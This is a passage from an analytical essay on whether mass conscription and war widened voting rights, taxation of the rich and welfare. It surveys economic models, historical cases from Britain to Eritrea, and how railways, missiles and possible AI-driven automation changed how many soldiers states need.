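| Above 57% | Pays the conscripts and stays in power |

Between 25.6 and 43 percent, the elite would be better off winning and sharing power than losing. But everyone can see that it would break a promise to share power once it had won, so it can't make the trade.

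The cost of fighting also has to fall within a fairly narrow range, from about 1.46 to 1.86. Below that range, a promise of money would work wherever a promise of the vote would, so the elite would never offer the vote. Above it, even the payments made under democracy would not be enough to make conscripts fight. With these figures, mass armies lead to democracy only under rather special conditions.

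### Replacing the conscripts with machines

Suppose the elite can replace its conscripts with machines that fight equally well, at a cost of *c* per elite member in every period, starting now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 10*c*. Democracy costs 1.28 per period, but only from the next period on, so its discounted total is 0.9 × 1.28 / 0.1 = 11.52. The elite therefore prefers machines to democracy if *c* is below about 1.15.

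If the elite pays for the machines alone, 1.15 per member comes to about 13 percent of national income. If it can make everyone contribute through the proportional tax, the machines could cost up to 23 percent of national income and the elite would still prefer them to democracy. Machines could therefore end the bargain even if they cost more than soldiers' wages, as long as they cost the elite less than sharing power. What such machines would really cost, and whether they could win, are separate questions.

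Machines could weaken the bargain before anyone has built them. The elite keeps its wartime promise of the vote because it will need conscripts again. If everyone expects machines to be ready before the next war, conscripts can't enforce the promise by threatening not to fight in that war. In the example, the elite would break its promise if it could buy machines after the war for less than 1.28 per member per period. Conscripts who foresaw this would not fight hard in the present war, and the country could lose.

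The model counts factory work as war effort, so the price *c* must also cover automating the jobs of the workers who supply the army. Otherwise the elite would still have to satisfy those workers.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, which would eliminate shirking. The paper also mentions that advanced AI might let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite gives up power only because it can't bind itself to pay. If it could, it would promise money and keep the vote to itself, even while it still needed conscripts. Citizens would at least have a secure income if they got the commitment before machines made them unnecessary.

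### Coercion, revolt and existing democracies

In the model, shirkers are punished only by losing future payments, but real armies imprison and shoot deserters. In the example, where half of shirkers are caught and fighting costs a conscript the equivalent of 1.8 periods' income, a punishment worth 3.6 periods' income would make conscripts fight without any reward. Most people would consider execution much worse than that. Coercion probably can't replace rewards altogether, though, because fear works better against desertion than against a lack of initiative, which is hard to prove. Closer surveillance would also help the elite by reducing the payments needed. If the army in the example caught every shirker, the elite would pay money once defeat threatened 35 percent of its income and would never offer the vote.

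Ticchi and Vindigni's model also leaves out revolt. In a theory by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, the poor occasionally manage to threaten a revolution, and the rich give them the vote because nobody would believe a promise of future income. The reasoning is much the same as in Ticchi and Vindigni, but the people's leverage comes from their ability to threaten the elite rather than from fighting for it. A machine army that only fought foreigners would leave this leverage intact, but one that could also police the streets might not.

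Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, compared both theories with 270 moves towards democracy since 1800. The wish to motivate citizens to fight, in a war or a civil war, probably played a part in about 5 percent of them, including Italy's widening of the franchise in 1912 during its war in Libya. Fear of revolution fits a similar share. In about 74 percent of cases, rulers lost control at least partly through their own mistakes. This is a serious problem for any theory in which elites choose democracy deliberately. It counts somewhat less against the claim that war widened the vote step by step, because Treisman looked for large jumps in democracy or the crossing of a threshold.

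He also found that wars brought democracy in ways Ticchi and Vindigni's model excludes. Defeat in the Falklands discredited Argentina's generals, and Japan became a democracy under American occupation. In the model, a defeated country stays under foreign control permanently, so neither could happen.

Elites may also want more voters for reasons unrelated to conscription. *Democracy and International Conflict* (Vesperoni and Wärneryd, 2016) assumes that poorer people pay less of the tax for weapons and so prefer a larger defence budget. Giving them the vote commits the country to arming heavily, which can persuade a rival to arm less. In a contest between two states, only the stronger one gains by widening the vote, and the weaker one would do better to narrow it. The model includes military spending but no soldiers, so automation would not remove this motive. The motive does require that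 poorer citizens share in what the country wins and that the elite has no easier way to commit itself to a large budget.

Ticchi and Vindigni leave out the possibility that the elite could take power back, which is their most important omission for countries that are already democracies. They assume this can never happen, but their own American example casts doubt on that. Black men won the vote after the Civil War, partly in recognition of their service in the Union army, and southern states then kept most of them from using it for generations. *War and Democratic Backsliding* reports that only certain kinds of conflict since 1948, including civil wars, have caused lasting declines in democracy.

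Voters in a democracy would themselves have good reason to buy the machines, which would spare them from fighting and leave them better off as long as the democracy lasted. But a group that seized power would no longer have to worry that resentful conscripts would lose the next war. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI-run security forces could predict and prevent unrest, which would make it easier to roll back civil liberties. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, in *Forged Through Fire*, argue that democracy has collapsed quickly when elites no longer needed citizens to defend them. We can't use the model to estimate how likely this is, because it includes no coups and no institutions that might stop one.

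### Public goods and nation-building instead of votes

In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, conscripts have no patriotism. *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020) instead models soldiers whose willingness to fight depends partly on ideology and not on whether they can vote. The elite in this model can keep tax revenue for itself, spend it on public goods such as schools and hospitals, or use it to build a nation, for example by teaching everyone the same language. It can also offer soldiers a share of the spoils of war.

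The best way to motivate an army depends on its size. Loot worth a million coins gives 100 coins each to 10,000 soldiers, but only one each to a million soldiers. A public good doesn't shrink like this, because many people can benefit from it at once. Below a certain army size, the elite pays soldiers out of the spoils and provides no public goods. Above that size, it stops sharing the spoils and provides public goods that citizens would lose under a foreign government. Schools that teach in the national language motivate soldiers especially well, because the enemy would not provide them.

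In their main model, Alesina and colleagues assume that soldiers follow whatever rule would be best for citizens if everyone followed it. They get much the same results from a simpler version in which soldiers can leave the effort to others. The conscript in Ticchi and Vindigni's model is harder to motivate. He would enjoy the hospital but still shirk, because he expects his own effort to make no difference. Real soldiers are probably somewhere between the two. Many fight for their country or their comrades, but armies have never relied on this alone.

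Nation-building makes public goods more effective, because people who share a language and culture value the same services. But the elite can instead teach people to hate the enemy, which is cheaper because it makes defeat seem worse without giving citizens anything. In the model, governments prefer this form of indoctrination when they can raise little tax or face an enemy with much better public services. A mass army can therefore fight hard even when the state has made no concessions to its citizens.

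Alesina and colleagues leave out the problem of broken promises by assuming that the elite chooses its policies before the war and sticks to them. The elite therefore never has to share power to make its promises believable. The model fits some wartime states quite well. Japan's military grew more than twentyfold during the Second World War, and its government introduced health insurance, public pensions and the country's first public housing, but the country did not become more democratic until it lost the war.

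Alesina and colleagues note that armies in rich countries have been shrinking since the 1970s as weapons have become more precise. They don't run their model in reverse, but it fairly clearly implies that once an army falls below the critical size, an elite that cares only about its own income and winning wars would go back to paying a few specialists and keep the rest of the revenue. Governments might still keep conscription to build national feeling, as some politicians now propose, but conscripts serving for that purpose would have much less leverage than conscripts whose effort decides a war.

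## Evidence that mass warfare widened political rights

If rulers widened the vote to get men to fight, countries with conscript armies should have done so more often than others, especially when those armies were at war. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested this in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), using records of conscription and voting rights going back to 1817. They treated each country in each year as one observation and left out years when all men already had the vote. In the remaining 1,371 observations, governments extended the vote to men of new social classes 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985.

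Conscription alone made no detectable difference. It mattered only in combination with war, as the predicted chances of an extension in any one year show:

| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

These figures come from a model that takes account of income, economic growth, urbanization, the distribution of farmland and dependence on oil and minerals. Data on all of these exist for only 837 of the country-years. In simplified form, the model is:

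$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 0.33\,C - 0.13\,W + 2.00\,(C \times W) + \text{other factors}$$

*P* is the chance that the country widens the male vote this year. *C* is 1 if the country had conscription the year before and 0 if not, and *W* is defined the same way for war. When a country had both, the three terms add up to 2.20, which multiplies the odds by about nine. Almost all of the increase comes from the combined term, whose true multiplier could plausibly be anything from just over 1 to nearly 50. The evidence for some wartime effect is fairly good, but the averages that Ingesson and colleagues report imply only about 25 extensions and 120 years of war in this smaller sample, so the figure of 11.9 percent is too uncertain to rely on.

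Repeating the analysis for women's suffrage provides a check, because almost no state conscripted women. If conscript armies at war had seemed to bring women the vote too, the cause would probably have been something else about wartime. The analysis found no such link, but the estimate for women is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for men. The check also leaves out reforms that enfranchised both sexes, such as Britain's in 1918.

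Women's suffrage seems to have followed a different course. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that in 44 percent of the countries where women won the vote, they won it gradually, after some men already had it. In those cases, politicians mostly supported the reform when they expected women to vote for their party. But *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* points out that women often gained rights fastest during wars and revolutions and after the fall of empires.

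Ingesson and colleagues also found that, across 6,317 country-years of authoritarian rule, conscription did not make a transition to democracy more likely, even just after a war. Nor did it protect existing democracies from coups. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped to carry out the Chilean coup of 1973. French conscripts did refuse to join their generals' revolt against de Gaulle in 1961, but this was unusual. Ingesson and colleagues suggest that conscripts find it hard to coordinate a refusal, and that military skill in a conscript army is concentrated in its professional officers.

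Wars and conscription did not occur at random across countries, so none of this proves that they widened political rights. One of the further tests compares each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent features such as geography, but not of things that change in wartime, such as food shortages, strikes or a revolution next door. Several European countries widened the vote between 1917 and 1919, when all of these were happening at once. The data also record only whether a country had conscription, not how many men served, so they can't test Andreski's idea that a higher participation ratio brings more equality.

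Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, compiled worldwide records of voting rights, compared them with the size of each country's armed forces, and found that size "never matters". Growth in the army over the following year didn't matter either. Ingesson and colleagues took their suffrage data from Przeworski and his collaborators, so the two studies probably disagree because they measure different things. Serving in a large peacetime army is much less demanding than serving in a conscript army at war.

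### Britain, Canada and Germany

Britain introduced conscription in 1916, when about 40 percent of its men had no vote. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men of 19 and 20 who had served in the war. It also took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years, and so came close to trading votes for service. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, later wrote that conscription had made the country see the injustice of sending men to die for a policy they "had no share in fashioning", though by then those men were voters and he had good reason to flatter them.

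Parliament had to change the law before the next election anyway, because the old rules required a year's residence at one address and would have taken the vote from many soldiers and munitions workers. The Act widened the vote in Ireland too, although the government never managed to enforce conscription there. Women over 30 who met a property test gained the vote, and their war work was an important reason. But many of the women in the munitions factories were under 30 and remained excluded.

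In 1917, Canada's government needed conscripts but faced strong opposition to the draft. Its Military Voters Act gave the vote to everyone serving in the forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21. A second law gave the vote to close female relatives of soldiers and took it from conscientious objectors and many immigrants from enemy countries. The government then won an election fought over conscription. Military service did earn people the vote, but the government was also choosing the voters most likely to support the draft. The new voters helped it compel other men to serve, which fits poorly with the theory that conscripts win rights by threatening to withhold their effort.

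In Germany, men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag, from 1871, just after conscript armies had defeated France. Ingesson and colleagues count this as support for their argument. However, Bismarck had already introduced the same franchise in the North German Confederation in 1867, partly because he expected loyal peasants to outvote the liberals. Soldiers on active service could not vote. The chancellor answered to the emperor, not the Reichstag, so voters could not dismiss the government. In Prussia, the largest state, a bill to democratize the voting system failed shortly before the First World War (the vote is analysed in Ziblatt 2011). The Kaiser promised reform in 1917, but the Prussian lower house was still voting it down in the spring of 1918. Prussians got equal votes only after the revolution that November.

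### Votes to prevent a revolution

The main rival explanation is Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites gave people the vote to head off a revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, add that neither side knows in advance whether a rising would succeed. A successful revolution in a nearby country makes both the poor and the elite think that one could succeed at home. The elite can then take the risk, use force or extend the vote. It prefers extending the vote to using force if:

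$$\sigma > \frac{y_A - y_D}{1-\beta}$$

Here σ is the cost of repression to each member of the elite, *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>D</sub> are that member's incomes under autocracy and democracy, and β is again the weight given to the next period. With the invented figures used earlier, democracy lowers an elite member's income by 1.28 per period and β is 0.9, so the elite would prefer to share power only if repression cost each member more than 12.8, or about two and a half periods' income. A lower cost of repression therefore makes the elite less likely to extend the vote.

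Aidt and Jensen tested the theory by using revolutions in other countries as a measure of fear. Their main sample covered 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938, and a broader one covered up to 21 countries. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with a 75 percent increase in the odds of a suffrage reform that year. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution and weaker in more unequal countries, where the rich had more to lose from democracy. It hardly changed when they ended the analysis in 1913, so the reforms around the end of the First World War can't explain it. Liberal ideas could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms, so they also controlled for the number of liberal writers living in each country or in exile from it, and the result held.

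In the same data, being at war was associated with a rise of 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but there was no clear effect on the timing of reforms. Aidt and Jensen didn't separate conscript armies from others, so this is a rough test of the military bargain.

Przeworski's worldwide study concludes that the poorer classes mostly won the vote by threatening revolution. There is much less evidence about what rulers were thinking. Treisman cites political scientist David Art's study of 16 Western cases, which found significant evidence that fear of revolution prompted reform in only two cases and ambiguous evidence in three more.

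The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict many of the same things. Ingesson and colleagues argue that a bargain over service should bring votes for men during the war, whereas elite fear should bring wider democratic reforms just after it, when armed men come home. They found the first pattern and not the second. But a frightened elite might not wait for the soldiers to come home, and it would concede as little as it could. Aidt and Jensen argue that this usually meant a limited extension of the vote, with the old elite keeping control of an upper chamber. Przeworski finds that extensions of the vote were no more likely in war years than in ordinary years of peace.

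The dates of particular reforms are more helpful in separating the effect of war service from that of fear of revolution. The cross-party conference that proposed the vote for nearly all British men reported in January 1917, before either of that year's revolutions in Russia, so fear of Bolshevism can't have inspired the proposal, though it may have helped the bill through. In Sweden, fear of revolution seems the better explanation. The country was neutral, so it had no war service to reward, but its parliament agreed to universal and equal suffrage in December 1918, weeks after revolution broke out in Germany. Even there, campaigners had for years linked voting to military service with the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle".

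Better evidence would come from countries that fought with similar conscript armies but had different levels of unrest. If the military bargain was decisive, the calm countries should have widened the vote too, and cabinet papers should show ministers worrying more about recruitment and morale than about riots. In practice, the need for soldiers and the fear of revolt were often hard to separate, because a mass army arms and trains the people the elite fears. In Petrograd in 1917, strikes and bread riots became a revolution when the garrison's soldiers refused to keep shooting at the crowds.

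### Mass mobilization under dictatorships

About 34 million people served in the Soviet armed forces during the Second World War, but their service gained them no say in government. A state's need for its people is therefore not enough on its own to produce political rights.

Stalin's government relied partly on terror, rather than bargaining, to make soldiers fight. An order of 1941 made the families of officers who surrendered liable to arrest, and another in 1942 placed units behind the lines to stop men retreating. Military tribunals sentenced more than 150,000 soldiers to death. Stalin did make some concessions, such as letting the Orthodox Church elect a patriarch in 1943, and many peasants hoped he would abolish the collective farms after the war. He kept the farms, and sent many returning prisoners of war to camps or forced labour. But terror can't be the whole explanation, because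 the Germans' conduct also gave Soviet citizens reason to fight. The Germans let about three million Soviet prisoners die and treated civilians in occupied areas with great brutality, so even a soldier who hated Stalin could see that defeat would be worse.

Nazi Germany relied more on rewards. Its leaders remembered the collapse of 1918 and wanted to prevent another. They paid generous allowances to soldiers' families and promised a vast welfare state after the war, which the historian Götz Aly has called a form of bribery. Food taken from occupied countries and the labour of more than seven million foreigners, most of them forced, helped spare German civilians hardship. Many soldiers also believed in the regime or in the war against the Soviet Union. Those who wavered faced military courts, which had at least 15,000 German soldiers executed, compared with 48 in the First World War.

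North Korea and Eritrea have kept up mass service without a world war. North Korea has more than a million people in uniform out of about 26 million, and most men serve for eight years or more. The state controls what people learn about the outside world, punishes families for one member's offences and teaches that an American attack is always near. Eritrea's national service officially lasts 18 months, but the government made it open-ended after war with Ethiopia broke out in 1998. Eritrea has never held a national election or put its 1997 constitution into force. Hundreds of thousands of Eritreans have fled, many to escape service. Leaving is a way of withholding cooperation, but it also removes the people most likely to oppose the regime. Conscription helps the Eritrean government control the population as well as defend the country, and it continued after the two countries made peace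 in 2018.

The "garrison state" hypothesis, which Rousseau's *War and Rights* contrasts with the more hopeful view of war, predicts results like these. According to the hypothesis, a severe and lasting threat pushes states towards authoritarian rule. Rulers can use the threat to justify censorship and the arrest of opponents, and the population may agree that this is no time for politics.

Defenders of the bellicist claim can reply that rulers can reward cooperation with things other than votes. Ticchi and Vindigni's model predicts payment instead of votes when defeat would be ruinous. This fits Nazi Germany reasonably well but the Soviet Union badly, since Soviet citizens got so little. A better reply, in line with Andreski's "facility of suppression", is that a soldier who expects to be shot for hanging back has little bargaining power. But this narrows the claim considerably, because it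 then applies mainly where people already have some protection from the state, through independent unions, parties, courts or a parliament. Defenders can also argue that coercion makes dictatorships fight less effectively, which is a question about what competition between states rewards.

The statistics are consistent with this narrower claim. On paper, the Soviet Union gave all adults the vote from 1936, and North Korea does so today. Ingesson and colleagues' test of suffrage leaves out countries where all men already have the vote, so it doesn't cover regimes like these. In their test of transitions to democracy, which does cover dictatorships, they found that conscription made no difference. War seems to have helped people who already had some role in the political system gain a larger one, but there is little sign that it opened up closed political systems.

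### Taxes on the rich

As a concession, wartime governments in the democracies taxed elites much more heavily. In a Stanford News interview, *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve said that no country taxed top incomes at more than 10 percent before 1914. During and just after the First World War, the top rate rose from 7 to 77 percent in the United States, from about 8 to 60 percent in Britain and from 2 to 50 percent in France.

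Scheve and his colleague David Stasavage explain this in terms of fairness. Conscription works like a tax that takes men's time and sometimes their lives. Rich men were often too old to serve, and some owned shares in companies profiting from the war. Campaigners could therefore argue that a state which conscripted labour should conscript wealth too (Scheve and Stasavage 2010, *The Conscription of Wealth*). Governments also needed money and the rich had it, which must be part of the explanation. But a government can also raise money for war by taxing wages and ordinary goods, so need alone doesn't explain why the burden shifted so far towards the rich.

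*Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examined two centuries of inheritance taxes and found very strong evidence that mass mobilization raised them, but little evidence that wider suffrage did. This counts against the other obvious explanation, that poorer voters taxed the rich once they had the vote. Work by Juliana Londoño Vélez, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), similarly found that wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served raised top income tax rates substantially, and that the effect lasted. Both findings count against expecting the vote alone to protect ordinary people's share of income once their labour no longer matters.

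*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) uses data from up to 18 countries and finds that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to block them. Conscripts' sacrifices gave them a good argument for these taxes, but the rich expected the war to destroy some of their wealth and wanted lower taxes to make up for it.

High taxes also proved easier to undo than the vote. EuropeNow's review of Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* notes that supporters of progressive taxes lost ground as memories of the world wars faded. The top American rate was above 90 percent for most of the 1950s but had fallen to 28 percent by 1988, while nobody in those decades seriously proposed taking the vote back from the working class. The end of mass warfare may be only one cause of the tax cuts, since other things had changed by then, including the ease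 of moving money abroad.

### Welfare as a concession and as an investment

In the age of mass armies, states did some things for their people to get stronger soldiers, rather than as concessions. Army doctors found nearly half of the men they examined in York, Leeds and Sheffield between 1897 and 1901 unfit to serve. In Austria-Hungary, 70 percent of recruits failed their first medical examination in 1912. Governments responded by restricting child labour and improving children's nutrition and health. In 1917 Lloyd George warned that Britain could not maintain "an A-1 empire with a C-3 population", using the army's grades for fitness. A state may look after people for as long as it needs them fit to serve, even if they cannot refuse.

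Germany's Auxiliary Service Law of 1916 looks much more like a bargain. The government wanted to direct men aged 17 to 60 into war work but feared strikes if it simply ordered them to go. In return for cooperation, it recognized the trade unions and set up workers' committees in larger firms. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted that Germany could not win the war "against the working class". Factory workers could slow production without anyone being able to prove it was deliberate, so they had at least as much leverage as the men at the front.

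After the fighting stopped, governments had to deal with millions of armed, trained and possibly unemployed men. Britain began paying unemployed ex-servicemen in 1918, extended the payments to civilians, and widened its unemployment insurance in 1920, largely because ministers feared what would happen when the payments ran out. This fits the theory about revolution better than the one about service. War also left behind widows, orphans and disabled veterans, whom almost any government would have had to support. In Germany, social spending resulting from the wars averaged 17.1 percent of total expenditure between 1927 and 1960.

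Mass warfare was not necessary for a generous welfare state. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and, with a strong labour movement behind the effort, built one of the most extensive welfare states in the world. In many of the countries that did fight, social spending stagnated or fell during the war because governments spent the money on weapons. Wartime promises mattered more than wartime budgets. Britain's Beveridge Report of 1942 proposed insurance against poverty for everyone, and after 1945 a Labour government, answerable to the voters who had heard those promises, carried much of it out. The Nazi regime promised something similar, but it lost the war, so we don't know whether it would have kept its promise.

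Even in a democracy, veterans of the same war did not always receive the same benefits. The American GI Bill of 1944 paid for education or training for 7.8 million veterans and helped many buy homes. In the South, white officials and banks kept many Black veterans from using it. Most Black veterans there still could not vote, so the politicians who ran the programme locally had little to fear from them.

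## How technology set the number of soldiers a war needed

For most of history, no ruler could have fed an army of millions in the field, however willing the population was to serve. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways made such armies possible and that missiles and other accurate long-range weapons later made them less useful. If they are right, much of the leverage ordinary people had as soldiers depended on temporary conditions in transport and weapons technology.

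### Railways and the mass army

Before railways, armies mostly fed themselves from the farmland they crossed, so the harvest limited their size. Napoleon's armies were famously fast, partly because they would have gone hungry if they had stayed in one place. Trains removed this limit by carrying food and ammunition to the troops, and the telegraph let generals command much larger forces. France was the first country to make significant use of railways in war, during its Italian campaign of 1859.

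Onorato and colleagues measured troops as a share of population in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They counted troops under national command for use against foreign enemies and left out reserves, colonial troops and police. Their main tests cover 443 country-years of war. The early figures are patchy. The *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* lists only five estimates for Spain in two centuries, and some figures for other countries are official strengths that armies may never have reached.

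In years of war, great powers had an average of 1.8 percent of their population in the armed forces in the seventeenth century, 1.6 percent in the eighteenth and 1.7 percent in the nineteenth. The average doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth century. The highest early figure, 19 percent for Sweden in 1632, is misleading because Sweden hired so many foreigners. Foreigners made up more than four-fifths of its troops in several key battles late in the Thirty Years War.

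France shows the change most clearly:

| Year | War | Size of the forces | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1693 | Nine Years' War | 362,000 | almost 2% |
| 1747 | War of the Austrian Succession | 364,000 | about 1.7% |
| 1794 | Revolutionary Wars | 732,000 | 2.7% |
| 1812 | Napoleonic Wars | 800,000 | 2.7% |
| 1918 | First World War | about 5.3 million | about 16% |
| 2000 | none | about 300,000 | about 0.5% |

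France's revolutionary army was twice the size of its army of 1747, but the population had also grown, so the share in uniform rose by only about 60 percent. By 1797 that share had fallen back to 1.4 percent. Many historians and political scientists nonetheless date the mass army to the French Revolution, and above all to the *levée en masse* of 1793, a decree that made the whole nation liable to serve. Napoleon later returned to an older kind of conscription, in which a rich man could pay someone to take his place.

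Onorato and colleagues also looked for sudden changes across all thirteen powers. In simplified form, their estimate is:

$$M = a + 0.3\,D_{1789} + 2.1\,D_{1859} - 2.0\,D_{1970}$$

*M* is the percentage of the population in the forces during a war, and *a* is each country's starting level. Each *D* is 0 before the year shown and 1 from then on. The year 1970 marks the arrival of effective cruise missiles. The change at 1789 is too small to distinguish from zero, but the changes at 1859 and 1970 are large and clear. By this estimate, a great power at war after 1970 mobilized only a slightly larger share of its population than one at war before the French Revolution.

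These figures count the men serving at one time, not everyone who served over a whole war. Roughly two million Frenchmen served in Napoleon's armies, so many more families had a son in the army than the figure for 1812 suggests. The idea of national service may also have influenced later armies. The historian Dennis Showalter, writing for HistoryNet, calls the *levée* incomplete and temporary but thinks its principle of public service made lasting mass armies possible. Onorato and colleagues find some support for this. They use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, since schools taught children to think of themselves as French or German. Literacy alone made no difference to army size, but in countries with many railways, higher literacy generally went with larger armies.

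The evidence on railways is fairly strong. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime, or between 32,000 and 35,000 after controlling for factors such as population, wealth and democracy. Railways account for nearly all of the jump in army size after 1859, but only about half of the jump in the share of the population mobilized. Better rifles or healthier recruits might explain some of the rest.

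States that wanted large armies might have built railways for that purpose, so the track could be a result of military ambition and not a cause of mobilization. Onorato and colleagues respond with earlier research showing that governments facing military threats tended to nationalize their railways, but then usually built less new track than private companies did elsewhere. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which didn't need trains to reach a battle. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 percent and the army by more than 1,200 percent. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Britain fought Napoleon largely at sea and Germany largely on land.

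Railways also changed who had to serve. Countries with more track were more likely to have universal conscription, which did not exempt men of property, though they were no more likely to have conscription of any kind. For the first time, middle-class men served in large numbers beside peasants and the urban poor.

The same data offer weak evidence that political rights helped governments fill these armies. After allowing for the other factors, democracies at war had about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in uniform than other great powers. This fits the idea that people cooperate more readily with a government they can vote out. However, few of the great powers were democracies, and the two world wars strongly influence the result.

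### Forecasts of small armies before 1939

After the First World War, several military writers expected machines to make the mass army obsolete. *A Battle of Terror*, a 1928 newspaper report, describes a forecast published that year by the British officer J. F. C. Fuller. He imagined a 1946 army of 60,000 with 2,000 fighting machines, able to advance a hundred miles a day. Basil Liddell Hart, also British, argued in 1925 that the armies of 1914 to 1918 had been too big to manoeuvre, too exposed to gunfire and too hard to supply. He expected fleets of tanks, and eventually aircraft carrying gas, to win wars quickly by striking at command posts and cities. He thought infantry would be kept mainly to guard fortified bases.

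In France, Charles de Gaulle (1933), then a major, called for a professional armoured corps of about 100,000 because modern weapons needed practised crews. He was more cautious than the British writers, as he wanted to add this corps to the conscript army, which he still considered the main part of France's defence, though slow to assemble. He developed the idea in a book that attracted attention in Germany and the Soviet Union but was largely ignored, misread or rejected by French leaders, according to *Between the Maginot Line Doctrine and Blitzkrieg*.

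All three men were partly right about how battles would go. In May 1940, ten German armoured divisions led the attack that broke the French front, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. But more than a hundred other divisions also took part, and most of their infantry marched, with horses pulling their supplies. When Germany used the same method against the Soviet Union in 1941, it failed to win quickly, and both sides spent the next four years replacing enormous losses.

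In *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict*, the economic historian Mark Harrison counts about 106 million combatant-years (one person serving for one year) on the Allied side of the Second World War and 77 million on the Axis side. The two sides also produced some 267,000 armoured vehicles and 514,000 combat aircraft. They used far more machines than Fuller had imagined, but they still needed millions of soldiers. Britain alone had about 4.7 million people in uniform in 1945, according to the History Learning Site.

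The forecasts failed largely because they were based on a mechanized army attacking an unmechanized one. Once both sides had tanks, the side with more had the advantage, and it needed crews, mechanics and drivers, as well as infantry to hold the ground the tanks took. Aircraft needed even more people. At its peak the American air force employed about 2.4 million, most of whom never flew in combat. Millions of others, many of them women, made the weapons. Liddell Hart had predicted that victory in a mechanical war would go to the country with the greatest industrial resources, but in the 1940s those resources included a huge industrial workforce. A machine that does the work of ten soldiers may therefore increase a state's need for people if its rivals also have the machine and people have to build and run it.

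Forecasts about bombing were also wrong. In *Forecasts of Future War*, Albright (1972) recalls that the American general Billy Mitchell predicted in 1919 that within ten years, a country with control of the air would be able to dictate peace to the United States. Other advocates of air power were certain that bombed civilians would force their governments to surrender. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War, but neither the British nor the German public forced a surrender. Albright quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who thought that such forecasts, including Fuller's, were logically plausible but had no connection with what happened. That is somewhat unfair to Fuller, whose forecast was partly borne out by the German campaign in France in 1940, but it is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of how many people a future war will need.

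### Nuclear weapons, missiles and the decline of conscription

After 1945 many people expected nuclear weapons to end the mass army, and some governments planned on that basis. In the 1950s President Eisenhower cut the US Army and relied more on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper. Partly for the same reason, Britain announced in 1957 that it would end conscription, and its last conscripts left the forces in 1963.

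But nuclear weapons were of little use in smaller wars. The United States drafted about 1.5 million men during the Korean War and more than 1.8 million during the Vietnam War. In Europe, most members of both Cold War alliances kept large conscript armies. France had nuclear weapons from 1960 but did not release its last conscripts until 2001.

The prediction therefore came true slowly. The United States had about 12 million people in its forces in 1945, more than 8 percent of its population. In 1968 it had 3.5 million, less than 2 percent. It stopped drafting men in 1973, and in 2000 it had 1.4 million people in its forces, about 0.5 percent of the population. France, Italy and Spain moved to professional armies only after the Cold War, and more than half of the world's states still had some form of conscription in the early 2000s, according to *Military Conscription, Foreign Policy, and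 Income Inequality* (Konstantinidis, 2011).

Onorato and colleagues attribute much of the decline to weapons that can hit distant targets precisely, so that an army no longer has to concentrate its forces to attack. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners already feared that American precision weapons would make their plan to push a mass army quickly westwards in a European war unworkable. In the data, having cruise missiles was associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the share of the population mobilized for war, and of about 3 points after controlling for other factors.

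This result is much less secure than the one for railways. It disappears when Onorato and colleagues leave out the two world wars, which suggests that it mainly reflects the absence of a third world war. The great powers' wars after 1970 included Britain's over the Falkland Islands, and no government would have raised millions of men for that war, whatever the technology. The analysis also cannot separate the effects of different weapons, because replacing cruise missiles with nuclear weapons gives similar results. The arrival of cruise missiles had no clear effect on whether a country kept conscription.

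The timing in France, Italy and Spain suggests that the fall in external threat mattered at least as much as the weapons. Konstantinidis explains this with a model that also treats conscription as a tax on people's time. In the model, high earners dislike conscription because they lose the most income by serving, and low earners would be better off with a professional army that paid them a wage. Only middle earners favour some conscription, and more countries would use it when the threat is high.

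Nuclear weapons probably did more to prevent a war between great powers than to replace the soldiers who would have fought it. If so, the need for mass armies may only have been dormant. Governments seem to have allowed for its return. France and Germany suspended conscription but kept the legal power to restore it, American men still have to register for a possible draft, and several European countries have since brought conscription back.

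### Democracy after the draft

Democracy spread for about thirty years while armies shrank, although it should have weakened if rulers share power because they need soldiers. The number of democracies rose from roughly 40 in the mid-1970s to more than 80 by 2000, though the exact numbers depend on the definition. No rich democracy that ended conscription in this period took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted.

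Democracy helped end the American draft. Richard Nixon promised to end it in his 1968 presidential campaign, when the Vietnam War was becoming deeply unpopular. Voters thus used their political power to escape conscription, which, according to the bellicist account, had helped their ancestors win that power.

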